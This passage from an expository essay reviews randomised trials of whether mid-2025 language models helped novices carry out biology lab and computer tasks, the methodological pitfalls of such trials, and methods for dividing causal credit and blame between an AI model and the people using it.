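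By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Because the test compared the model with experts on written questions, it doesn't show whether a novice with o3 could do anything in a laboratory that a novice with a search engine couldn't.

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site tested this with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Over eight weeks, they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions, working alone on five tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77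 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group, and the scientists who judged the results did not know who had used it.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with the models did so, and five without.

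| Outcome in the Active Site trial | Internet plus models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Core task: cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Core task: molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Core task: virus production | 18% | 12% |

The one-sided P value for the main outcome was 0.759. If the models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the group with models would occur by chance about 76% of the time.

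The cell culture result came closest to statistical significance (P = 0.059), and people with the models succeeded at that task about six days earlier. The researchers also divided four of the five tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reached the fifth step of a task had already completed the first four, so a few people who started well could raise several of the completion rates at once.

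In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that the models made novices 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, and the estimated probability of any benefit was about 86%. The most likely interpretation is therefore a modest benefit, though the data are also compatible with no benefit.

Participants' impressions would have been a poor substitute for the trial. Between the second and eighth weeks, people without the models grew more convinced that AI would have helped them, while people with the models came to think it was helping them less.

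### What nine completions can rule out

A 95% interval for the difference in core-task completion runs from about −10 to 7 percentage points. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues had assumed that 19% of novices would finish without models and 40% with them. A panel of specialists and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) expected 12% and 27%. The data rule out these predicted gains of 22 and 15 points.

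The same data rule out much less when the effect is expressed as a ratio. People with the models were 0.79 times as likely to finish, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Both predictions implied that models would slightly more than double the completion rate, and a doubling lies inside that interval. The forecasters were clearly wrong about how often novices would finish, but they may have been right about the ratio.

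The right number to use depends on the decision. A laboratory manager who wonders whether novices can do this work unsupervised needs the percentages, which show that more than nine in ten failed in both groups. Someone worried about many people attempting a dangerous task also needs the ratio, because doubling a small success rate doubles the expected number of successes.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* warns that, with so few completions, one or two lucky participants could swing the result. Two more completions in the group with models would have put it ahead, at 7.8% to 6.6%. Hong and colleagues calculated that, at the completion rate they observed without models, their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

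Small gains on single steps can also produce a large relative gain in completing the whole task, which a trial the size of Active Site's would usually miss. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of success at each of three independent steps from 40% to 50%. The chance of completing all three nearly doubles, from 6.4% to 12.5%. A trial would need about 360 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance threshold, almost five times as many per group as Active Site had.

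Others had already over-read null results in this field. In January 2024, RAND published a study of whether models helped people plan biological attacks and concluded that models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack" by non-state actors. Walsh (2024) objected in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that this conclusion may overstate the results, because the study examined only planning.

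According to METR, the Active Site result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they learned the result. But they saw one another's forecasts at the same time, which may have contributed as much to the convergence as the trial result did.

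### Why novices gained more at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports a trial, led by researchers at Scale AI and SecureBio, that also compared novices who had models with novices who had only the internet. The 57 participants answered questions and solved problems on a computer, spending up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%.

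Novices with models had 4.16 times the odds of being right, where odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. The abstract describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but accuracy rose about 3.4-fold. The interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Both studies used models from around mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and both used the internet as the baseline. The results most likely differed because people had to do different things with the advice. On computer-based tasks, a model could often produce the whole answer, and the novice only had to submit it. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model working alone scored 49%, while novices using models scored 25%, so they could have nearly doubled their score by copying that model's answers.

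In the laboratory, participants had to recognise what they were looking at and work with their hands, so they couldn't just copy an answer from the screen. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A participant also had to complete three difficult tasks to count as a success, whereas the computer-based study scored each question separately and so collected many more results from each person.

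Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without models. This design controls well for differences in ability, but a result from ten people may not hold for novices in general.

One task in the computer-based study shows how much the baseline matters. The researchers gave participants in both groups the published paper that contained the key information. The score was 0.58 without models and 0.53 with them, with no detectable difference. The researchers suspect this is because models help most with finding the right source, which participants already had. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because the researchers also accidentally omitted part of the instructions, and models sometimes refused to help with the task.

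### Wrong advice and newer models

The Active Site participants had problems in the laboratory beyond poor manual skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) went back to the participants' conversations and notebooks and looked at a planning step in one of the core tasks, where participants had to choose the right materials from a list. This step required no manual skill, so models should have been good at it.

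Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of these as having chosen correctly. But many had requested several items, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues instead judged people by what they used in their last attempt, and found that 27 had chosen the wrong materials and another four an unsuitable method. That left 29 who could have succeeded at the manual part, and 12 of them did.

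Twelve successes out of 56 is 21%, which makes the manual work look like the main obstacle. Excluding people who chose wrongly leaves 29, and the success rate rises to 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues treat this as an upper figure, since the people excluded might have failed at the manual work too. The 29 may also have been more able than the rest. The counts show only why people with models failed, but uplift also depends on how often people without models made the same mistakes.

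Models released in 2026 no longer make several of these errors, and they give better answers to badly written questions, which novices tend to ask. The mid-2025 estimate is therefore probably too low for current models, and Rodriguez and colleagues think future trials could find greater uplift. The size of the increase is hard to predict from the quality of the advice, because novices can still fail while carrying out good advice.

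### What can change during a trial

The AI models available in the Active Site trial changed while it was running, unlike the drug in most medical trials. METR counted four frontier model releases during the trial, and participants with AI access received GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Everyone in that group got each new model at the same time, so the comparison with the internet group remained fair. But the result reflects access to a changing set of models, so nobody can attribute it to any one of them.

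Unannounced changes to a model do more damage. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model began refusing many more requests while a study was being planned, although its name had not changed. If some participants use the old version and others the new one, researchers may mistake a difference between versions for a difference between people.

The comparison group may also use AI in secret. Another practitioner noted that patients in a drug trial can rarely get the drug on their own, whereas anyone can open a chatbot. If a model raises success by 20 percentage points, but 30% of the comparison group use it and benefit just as much, the measured uplift shrinks to 0.7 × 20, or 14 points. Active Site blocked AI tools on the laptops it supplied, but four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported occasional use. Excluding them did not change the conclusions.

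Participants' skill with AI also affects the result, and that skill is growing. A practitioner at an AI company expected little uplift for someone who had never used such tools, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. In the Active Site trial, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Heavy users did no better at cell culture than light users, so more use was not enough by itself.

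Uplift trials measure how well people use a model now, but a company deciding whether to release it may need to know how well people will use it in a few years. METR adds that outside developers can take months to build the tools that make a model more useful. A trial may therefore understate what people will eventually be able to do with the model.

Baselines also change over time. Search engines now include AI-written answers, and the computer-based study required participants without models to avoid Google's. This kept AI answers out of the baseline but made it less like the internet people actually use. Updating the baseline with each new model can also hide gains that accumulate. If five models in a row each add 4 points to the one before, every trial against the previous model will show a small uplift, although the fifth model is 20 points above the starting point. Reporting each model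 against both its predecessor and a fixed older baseline would show the total change.

Participants also know whether they have AI, because there is no convincing placebo chatbot. Those who have it may try harder because they expect to succeed, or they may rely too much on the model. Paskov and colleagues note that whether this is an error depends on the trial's purpose. It distorts an estimate of what the model itself can do, but it may belong in an estimate of the model's effect in ordinary use, where people also have expectations.

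### Remedies and what they cost

The practitioners suggested remedies for most of these problems. Developers could guarantee researchers a fixed version of a model for the length of a study. Researchers could measure participants' skill with AI beforehand and balance it between the groups. At the end, they could also let people in the comparison group admit to using AI without losing their payment or facing another penalty.

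One practitioner proposed drawing comparison groups from the gradual release of new products. If a company gives some users access earlier for reasons unrelated to the users, such as limited server capacity, those still waiting can serve as the comparison. Such a study costs little and includes real users, but it only works if the company's reasons are unrelated to who would benefit.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* turns similar advice into 33 guidelines. Researchers should justify their choice of comparison, give both groups the same interface apart from the AI, and record which model version people used. Before collecting data, they should write down how they expect the model to help and what could stop it from helping. Otherwise a null result is hard to interpret, because the model may have given bad advice or people may have ignored good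 advice.

The guidelines also offer a standard form for reporting results, which names the people, the type of access, the size of the effect, the comparison and the period. For Active Site, it would read roughly as follows: among 153 people with little laboratory experience, access to mid-2025 models changed completion of the core tasks by an estimated −1.4 percentage points (95% interval about −10 to 7), compared with the internet alone, over eight weeks. Applying this result to experts, other tasks or newer models would require more evidence.

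Some of the guidelines are expensive to follow. Under them, new claims about AI's effects should have a P value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. A trial with a two-sided test then needs about 70% more participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a given effect. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four over a year, and METR considers skilled staff scarcer than money. The guidelines were also untested in practice when they were published.

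If a trial fixes the model version, that version may be out of date by the time the results are published. Active Site's participants finished in August 2025, and the paper came out in February 2026. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and relying on quicker written tests in between. This plan assumes that a company can tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. A company can do so with a model it runs on its own servers, but not with one people have already downloaded.

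### Novices or experts

All the participants in these trials were novices, partly because the researchers wanted to know whether AI widens the pool of people who can do dangerous work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* argues that it does, because novices with models beat experts without them on three of the four question sets for which both groups had scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and might have done better with more time.

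Experts are worth testing because they start closer to success. They can ask precise questions and notice when a model is wrong, so they may need only a little help. Helping a few experts could therefore produce more extra successes than helping many novices, even if the novices' success rate grows by a larger factor. Suppose 10,000 novices attempt a hard task and a model doubles their success rate from 0.1% to 0.2%. Ten more succeed. If 200 experts attempt it and the model raises their rate from 20% to 30%, twenty more succeed.

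METR calls for trials with experts, but warns that they will be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success in original research is harder to define than success at an established task. Whether a trial uses novices or experts, researchers can't recruit people who intend harm, so they have to use students or professionals as stand-ins, whose motives and persistence may be very different. Researchers should choose between novices and experts based on the decision the trial is meant to inform. A trial with novices can help judge how many people might gain a skill, but if it finds no effect, that is only weak evidence that the system wouldn't help experts.

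### Counting successes or watching people

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) question whether such trials should aim for statistical power at all. They asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, none with laboratory experience, to carry out a standard biology task. Five could use only the internet, and five could also use ChatGPT o1. Within two attempts, three people in the internet-only group and four in the ChatGPT group finished the task. A chemical test confirmed the intended product for two of the three who finished in the internet-only group and three of the four in the ChatGPT group.

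If ChatGPT made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this favourable to it half the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed any gap between the groups. The pilot therefore provides almost no evidence about the size of the uplift, and Romero-Severson and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They argue that people and settings vary too much for a single yes-or-no test to be useful, and that researchers should instead record in detail where people make mistakes and how they respond.

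Observations by Romero-Severson and colleagues support part of this argument. While preparing their study, they tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. People also found the voice and video distracting and went back to text. A count of successes would have missed these problems, which developers could fix to make a model more helpful. The researchers also saw a possible safeguard in having models refuse to explain specific laboratory equipment.

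Observation alone can't establish how much a model helps, because it doesn't show what people would have achieved without the model. A policy that depends on the size of the uplift needs an estimate from a comparison group. Detailed records are most useful when they come from a trial that is also large enough to estimate the uplift.

Choosing the task is difficult under either approach. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, because their own was too easy to reveal much uplift. In Active Site's trial, so few participants in either group completed the task that a large relative difference could have gone unnoticed. Dividing the task into parts that people can attempt separately helps with both problems, since someone who fails an early part still provides information about the later ones.

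Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest using a few large trials to find exactly where AI helps or misleads people, then turning those points into tests that researchers can repeat cheaply on every new model. The reanalysis of the Active Site transcripts did something similar when it identified a planning step where mid-2025 models gave bad advice. Researchers could test newer models on that step without bringing another 153 people into a laboratory.

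## Dividing credit between the model and the person

An uplift trial doesn't show what share of the final result was due to the model rather than the people who used it. Developers, campaigners and courts may want a single number, but often none exists. Even an evaluator who knew every counterfactual would face this problem, so more data wouldn't solve it.

### A result that needs both contributions

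In this invented example, a town is holding a public meeting. A model can write a personal invitation for each resident, and an organiser can go door to door. If the model works alone, no resident sees its invitations. If the organiser works alone, she delivers a standard letter. If both contribute, she delivers the personal invitations.

| Attendance (invented figures) | Without the organiser | With the organiser |
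|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 2% | 10% |
| With the model | 2% | 30% |

Together, the model and the organiser raise attendance from 2% to 30%, an effect of 28 percentage points. One way to divide this effect is to add them one at a time and credit each with the increase that follows. If the model is added first, attendance stays at 2%, so the model gets 0 points and the organiser gets all 28. If the organiser is added first, attendance rises to 10%, so she gets 8 points and the model gets the other 20. Both calculations are correct and use the same four figures.

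They disagree because of the joint effect, the part of a result that occurs only when the model and the human contribution are both present. Write Y(m, h) for attendance, where m is 1 if the model contributes and h is 1 if the organiser does. The joint effect is the combined effect minus what each achieves alone:

[Y(1,1) − Y(0,0)] − [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)] − [Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)] = 28 − 0 − 8 = 20.

The organiser can clearly claim credit for 8 points, since she would have produced them without the model. The other 20 points required both her and the model.

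If we credit each side with what the town would lose without it, we count those 20 points twice. The town would lose 20 points without the model and 28 without the organiser, so we would give 48 points of credit for a 28-point result. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in medicine in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*. In the data they use, the risk of lung cancer was 0.12% for people with neither risk factor, 0.95% for people who only smoked, 0.67% for people exposed only to asbestos, and 4.51% for people with both. If the groups are otherwise comparable and neither exposure ever prevents cancer, about 85% of the cancers among people with both exposures would not have occurred without smoking and about 79% would not have occurred without asbestos, which adds up to 164%.

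The joint effect can also be negative, when two contributions overlap. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) distinguishes synergistic causes, which have to act together, from redundant ones, where any one is enough. Suppose the model can email residents directly, and attendance is 2% with neither the emails nor the organiser and 10% with either or both. The joint effect is the combined gain minus each separate gain, or 8 − 8 − 8 = −8. Removing either one leaves attendance at 10%, so neither would get any credit for the 8-point gain in a removal test. Advice that a friend or a search engine would have supplied anyway is redundant in the same way.

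### The Shapley division

The best-known way to choose one division is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for sharing the gains of a cooperating group. It averages what each contributor adds over every order in which the group could form. The model adds 0 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so it gets 10. The organiser adds 8 if she comes first and 28 if she comes second, so she gets 18. With two contributors, each gets its individual effect plus half of the joint effect.

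Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions of fairness:

- The shares add up to the combined effect.
- Contributors who would add the same amount to any group get equal shares.
- A contributor who never adds anything gets nothing.
- When there are two results to divide, such as attendance at two meetings, a contributor's share of the total is the sum of its shares of each.

The essay *Shapley values* (2019) argues that the Shapley value measures impact better than asking what would have happened without one contributor, which can give odd results when several parties are involved. The Shapley value does avoid the double counting, since the two shares, 10 and 18, add up to the total of 28.

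But a fair division of credit does not predict the effect of removing the model. If the organiser stopped using it, attendance would fall by 20 points, not 10. Suppose she could instead spend the same money on newspaper advertisements that would add 15 points to what she achieves alone. If she compared 15 with the model's Shapley share of 10, she would choose the advertisements, but attendance would then be 25% instead of 30%.

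Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, make a related criticism of Shapley values in statistics, where researchers use them to rank the variables in a prediction model. They find a Shapley value of 7.2 hard to interpret, whereas leaving a variable out shows how much prediction error increases without it. They also see no reason to expect importance to be additive when variables interact, as they do in a joint effect, so they question the requirement that shares add up to the total.

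The division also depends on who counts as a contributor. Suppose the organiser can't hand out anything without a printer, who was part of the background in the calculation above. If the printer counts as a third contributor, the organiser and the printer get about 10.7 points each and the model's share drops from 10 to about 6.7, even though nothing in the town has changed and removing the model would still lower the total by 20 points.

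Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, argue that the four conditions are often too restrictive for explaining a model's predictions. They propose giving more weight to orders that fit the known causal sequence. The invitations existed before the organiser delivered them, so this approach could count the model first and give it 0 points. But coming first in time is a questionable reason to get no credit, since the result depended on the invitations as much as on their delivery.

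### Reporting a range instead of a share

Weitze (2025), in *Causal Attribution Bounds*, proposes reporting the full range of defensible divisions of credit instead of choosing one. The method covers two causes in sequence, where the earlier may influence whether the later happens. A division is defensible if it credits each cause with all of its individual effect and any share, from none to all, of their joint effect. The attribution bounds are the least and most credit a cause can receive under these rules.

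Suppose the organiser would have gone door to door even if the model had not existed. The model's contribution is then between 0 and 20 points, and hers is between 8 and 28. If attendance with both contributions had been 10% instead of 30%, there would have been no joint effect, and the upper and lower bounds would have been equal, at 0 points for the model and 8 for the organiser. The share due to the AI has a single value when there is no joint effect.

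The bounds are wider if the organiser acts only because of the model's request. Without the model she would have stayed at home, so all 28 points depend on both her and the model, including the 8 that she could have produced with her standard letter.

| Points of attendance | Bounds for the model | Bounds for the organiser |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser would have acted anyway | 0 to 20 | 8 to 28 |
| Organiser acts only because the model asked | 0 to 28 | 0 to 28 |
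| No joint effect, and organiser would have acted anyway | 0 | 8 |

Weitze shows that the Shapley value comes in two versions, so it doesn't settle how to divide credit when the model recruits the organiser. One version holds her decision fixed when the model is removed, and gives the model 10 points and her 18. The other lets her decision change, and gives each of them 14.

A model that can act only through one person has no effect when that person is absent, so its individual effect is zero and everything it adds or takes away is joint. If none of the joint effects is negative, the lower bound on the model's credit is 0 and the upper bound is the effect that a randomised trial of access to the model would measure, which is 20 points if the organiser would have acted anyway and 28 if she would not. If the personal invitations had put people off, so that attendance with both contributions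 was only 5%, the joint effect would be −5 points and the bounds would run from −5 to 0.

Weitze's rules exclude some common practices. For example, online advertisers often credit a sale entirely to the last advertisement the customer saw, even if only an earlier one influenced the purchase. Applied to an AI whose suggestions people carry out, this rule would always give the person all the credit, because the person acts last.

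To measure the bounds, Weitze would randomise who is allowed to act. Telling organisers when to act would override the decisions whose causes researchers want to understand. In a study of many towns, each town would either have the model or not, and its organisers would be either free to act or barred from acting. Comparing the four resulting groups gives the bounds, provided that the different kinds of joint effect all work in the same direction on average.

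Weitze also calculates bounds from two existing experiments. In one, participants read a news story about either Latino or European immigrants, and researchers measured their anxiety and their attitudes to immigration. The story's framing and the readers' anxiety together raised negative sentiment by 0.45 standard deviations. Depending on the rule for dividing credit, the framing's share ranged from 0.04 to 0.16 and the anxiety's from 0.30 to 0.41. The framing's share was statistically distinguishable from zero at the high end of its range but not at the low end. A researcher could therefore choose a rule to suit the desired conclusion. An AI developer could do the same, claiming 20 of the meeting's 28 points in an advertisement and 0 when responding to a complaint.

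The other experiment gave growth-stunted toddlers in Jamaica psychosocial stimulation, a nutritional supplement, or both, and measured their earnings as adults. The estimated joint effect was close to zero, so the bounds for stimulation were tight, from 0.172 to 0.178 on a logarithmic scale of earnings, and the choice of rule hardly matters. But the tight attribution bounds do not make the estimate precise, because the follow-up included only 105 people and the effect of stimulation was not clearly distinguishable from zero.

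Weitze thinks attribution is mainly useful for communicating how a result came about, and that people who can analyse a decision directly should do so. An organiser deciding whether to keep the model should compare 30% attendance with 10%, and that comparison doesn't depend on how the credit is divided.

### Contribution and blame

Contribution depends on what would have happened otherwise. Blame also depends on what someone knew or should have known, and on what they would have had to give up to act differently. Someone who contributed little can still be held fully responsible. Luo and colleagues cite *Sienkiewicz v. Greif*, a 2011 UK Supreme Court case about an asbestos-related cancer. Exposure at work had raised the risk by only about 18%, but the court held the employer fully responsible because the increase was material.

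Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, build on a formula that reduces blame when avoiding the harm would have been costly:

blame = δ × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N.

Here δ is how much the agent believed its action raised the probability of the bad outcome, compared with the alternative, and N controls how much weight cost gets. The formula can also use the beliefs the agent ought to have had, since a drunk driver who sincerely thinks he is safe to drive is still to blame for the crash.

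The formula fails for groups. In Friedenberg and Halpern's example, 100 fishermen share a lake whose fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects ten others to overfish and concludes that holding back would not save the fish. They all overfish and the fish die out, yet the formula assigns each fisherman almost no blame. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore calculate blame for groups first, taking into account how hard it would have been to coordinate, and then divide it among the members using the Shapley value.

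In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) object that Shapley-style methods give the most blame to whoever contributes most. A doctor who handles most of a clinic's patients may well be involved in most of its errors without being careless. This is a good reason not to treat shares of contribution as shares of blame. The objection is weaker against Friedenberg and Halpern, who use the Shapley value to divide blame that they have already adjusted for beliefs and costs. Qi and colleagues cite *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) in support, but that paper is about explaining machine learning models' predictions, not blame.

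Qi and colleagues' own framework uses a structural causal model, a set of equations specifying how each variable depends on the others and on background factors. In their main example, an AI model examines a chest X-ray for pneumonia. When it is confident, its diagnosis stands without an intermediary, unlike the output of the model that writes invitations. When it is unsure, it flags the image and a doctor decides. The baseline is a doctor who reads every image, so for each error the researchers can ask whether the doctor alone would have made it too.

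One framework classifies an error as avoidable if the doctor alone would have been right, and inevitable otherwise. It was tested on a public set of X-rays, with a weaker image-recognition model as the AI and a stronger one standing in for the doctor.

| Kind of error | Number | Who is responsible under the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable | 73 | The AI and the designers of the flagging mechanism |
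| Inevitable, not flagged | 83 | The AI and the designers of the flagging mechanism |
| Inevitable, flagged | 2 | The doctor |

Flagging the 83 images would not have prevented the errors, because the doctor would have made the same ones. Qi and colleagues still hold the AI and its designers responsible, arguing that a responsible system should always consider that a human might be able to help. Compared with the doctor working alone, the AI made the difference in 73 of the 158 errors, but by that standard it and its designers are responsible for 156.

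Causal evidence can establish the figure of 73, but the figure of 156 also depends on a view about how AI systems should behave. The framework represents that view as adjusted probabilities but gives no formula for them, so in practice the three categories determine who is responsible. Even the 73 is not a net effect, because it leaves out images that the AI diagnosed correctly and the stand-in doctor would have misdiagnosed.

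### Tracing who introduced an idea

Conversation logs seem to offer a more direct way of dividing credit, because they record who suggested what. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoTrace, a tool that analyses such logs automatically. It breaks the goal of a conversation into checkable requirements, such as including a rest stop after lunch in a one-day New York itinerary. It then uses language models to judge which earlier messages influenced each requirement. A message has direct influence if it introduces or changes the requirement, and indirect influence if it prompts the other party to do so, as when a user sees a draft and realises what is missing. CoTrace scores each influence from 1 to 5 and adds up the scores for each speaker.

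The researchers applied CoTrace to 638 real logs of people using chatbots for programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Models accounted for 11–26% of goal-shaping, although they did almost all of the work to carry out the goals. Their share of goal-shaping was larger for details than for overall aims. In the abstract on the ICML conference website, their share is about 10% "at the macro level", while models introduced 33% of the specific requirements in writing, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis.

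These percentages describe who voiced an idea, but the person might have thought of it without the model. If a model proposes a rest stop to 100 travellers and they all accept, a trace attributes all 100 stops to the model, even if 60 of the travellers would have added one themselves.

A trace can also miss influence. CoTrace compares each requirement only with earlier turns whose content is similar to the turn that introduced it, so it may not count a remark on another subject that helped prompt the requirement. If a model discourages someone from an idea before they mention it, the log contains nothing to trace. A model can also be the first to state an idea without being its source. In the lottery experiment described earlier, the donations that ChatGPT-5.5 suggested had probably come partly from the participants.

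Kim and colleagues checked samples of CoTrace's output by hand and found it more than 90% accurate. This shows that human readers interpret the logs much as CoTrace does, but neither method can show what the user would have done without the model. Kim and colleagues call the scores "analytical estimates rather than ground-truth measures of responsibility".

In one simulation, language models played both the user and the assistant. When the simulated user could give vague directions, the assistant's share of the requirements rose from 31% to 70%. Real users may be vague because they have no plan, or because they expect the assistant to fill in what they would have asked for anyway. The assistant's share would rise in both cases, but the assistant would affect the plan much more when the user didn't start with one. A larger role in setting requirements didn't necessarily improve the work. The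 number of requirements in a session had almost no correlation with the quality of the result.

Kim and colleagues also showed ten people CoTrace's analysis of their own conversations with a model, after which the participants rated their own contribution to carrying out the task 1.8 points lower on a five-point scale. Kim and colleagues conclude that people misjudge their contributions. They may be right, but the change shows only that people moved towards CoTrace's account, perhaps partly because the tool showed them numbers. In a smaller test, two teaching assistants used CoTrace to review the same students' logs. One gave a student a grade of 0 and the other left it at 100, so they disagreed about what the student deserved even with the same record of contributions.

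Researchers could test whether a suggestion changed a plan by showing it to only a random half of users, as in the design described earlier for personal advice. Testing every suggestion in a long conversation this way would take a great many participants. CoTrace could identify the suggestions that seem to have shaped the plan most, so that researchers can test those first.

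## Whether a suggestion caused one particular event

Suppose the 300 people at the invented town meeting pass a motion to save the bus route by 150 votes to 149, with one abstention. The model's message brought 80 of them. If those 80 split 41 to 39 in favour, the motion would have lost by 109 to 110 without them. If they split 40 to 40, it would have passed anyway, by 110 to 109. The message raised attendance by 8 percentage points in both cases, so we can't tell from its average effect whether it decided the vote.

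Someone who investigates an accident, or sues over one, wants to know what caused that particular event, which philosophers call a question of actual causation. A message's average effect doesn't settle this question, because the message may have made no difference on that occasion even if it usually works, or may have been decisive even if it rarely does.

### The but-for test

The usual starting point is the but-for test. A suggestion is a but-for cause of an event if the event would not have happened without it. In the earlier notation, this means Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0 in that one case. The message is a but-for cause if the 80 split 41 to 39, but not if they split 40 to 40. Carro and Lagnado (2026) point out in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* that establishing legal liability requires showing that the defendant was a but-for cause of the injury.

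Something can pass the but-for test without being the main cause. When a motion passes by one vote, each of the 150 people who voted for it is a but-for cause, and so is the person who booked the hall. Dividing the credit among them is a separate problem.

The but-for test gives odd results when a backup cause would have produced the same event. Suppose a resident wants to send the council a written objection. She asks a chatbot for the deadline, learns that it is Friday, and files on Thursday. Her neighbour had planned to phone her on Friday morning if she still hadn't filed. Without the chatbot, she would have filed after his call, so the chatbot's answer is not a but-for cause of her objection. The neighbour's call isn't a cause either, because he never made it. The test therefore identifies no source of information as a cause of her objection, even though she learned the deadline from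 the chatbot.

One response is to describe the outcome more narrowly. The chatbot's answer is a but-for cause of her filing on Thursday, since she would otherwise have filed on Friday. But with a narrow enough description, almost anything counts as a cause. A slow lift that delayed her by a minute is a but-for cause of her filing at 2:14 instead of 2:13.

### Holding the backup in place

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a better repair. In the simplified version that Halpern published in 2015, it works like this:

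1. Check that the candidate cause and the outcome both happened.
2. Pick some other facts about the case and hold them as they actually were. It is also permissible to pick none.
3. Remove the candidate cause while those facts stay fixed. If the outcome disappears for at least one choice of facts, the candidate passes.
4. Check that no smaller part of the candidate would have passed alone, so that irrelevant extras don't count as causes.

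To apply this to the objection, let C be 1 if the chatbot gives the deadline, N be 1 if the neighbour phones, and F be 1 if the resident files. She files if either source informs her, and the neighbour phones only if the chatbot has not:

F = 1 if C = 1 or N = 1; N = 1 − C.

The actual values are C = 1, N = 0 and F = 1. Setting C to 0 makes N equal 1, so F stays at 1 and the chatbot's answer fails the but-for test. But if N is held at its actual value of 0, setting C to 0 makes F equal 0, so the chatbot's answer is an actual cause. The neighbour's call fails at step 1. Any single factor that passes the but-for test also passes this one, because an analyst can choose to hold nothing fixed.

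Ties are still hard to judge. Suppose the neighbour's text message and the chatbot's answer arrive together, and either would have been enough. Removing one while holding the other fixed doesn't change the outcome. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, only the pair is a cause and each message is part of it, whereas under the earlier Halpern–Pearl definitions each message is a cause by itself. The result also depends on which facts the analyst includes in the model, and two careful analysts may include different ones.

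The repaired test also relies on a scenario that would not have happened, in which a neighbour promises himself he will phone and then doesn't, so it is a poor guide to whether to keep the chatbot. If the council is considering withdrawing it, what matters is that this resident would have filed anyway. The Halpern–Pearl answer is more useful to a company that wants to know how its model was involved in an incident, because help that somebody used may reveal a fault worth fixing, even if a backup made that help unnecessary this time.

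### The probability of necessity

Both tests assume that the analyst knows what would have happened under each change. Usually nobody knows whether a particular person would have acted without a suggestion, and the best anyone can do is to estimate a probability. The probability of necessity is the chance that an outcome which followed a suggestion would not have occurred without it:

PN = P(Y(0) = 0 | the suggestion was made and the outcome occurred).

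Even a perfect randomised trial does not generally fix this number, because it never shows both outcomes for one person. Jin Tian and Judea Pearl showed in 2000 that a trial does limit it. If p₁ is the rate of the outcome with the suggestion and p₀ the rate without it, then

max(0, (p₁ − p₀) / p₁) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − p₀) / p₁).

In the UK trial of personal advice from GPT-4o, 75.6% of the advised participants said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of controls. If the control figure is the share who would have acted without advice, then of every 1,000 advised people, 756 acted and 595 would have acted anyway. At most 595 of the 756 would have acted anyway, so at least 161 of them, or about 21%, acted because of the advice. The other 405 of the 1,000 would not have acted without advice, so at most 405 of the 756, or about 54%, acted because of it.

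The lower bound is exact if the advice never stopped anyone from doing something they would otherwise have done. Statisticians call this assumption monotonicity. Each person the advice put off has to be balanced by another whom it persuaded, because the totals are fixed. If it put off d people in every 1,000, then

PN = (161 + d) / 756.

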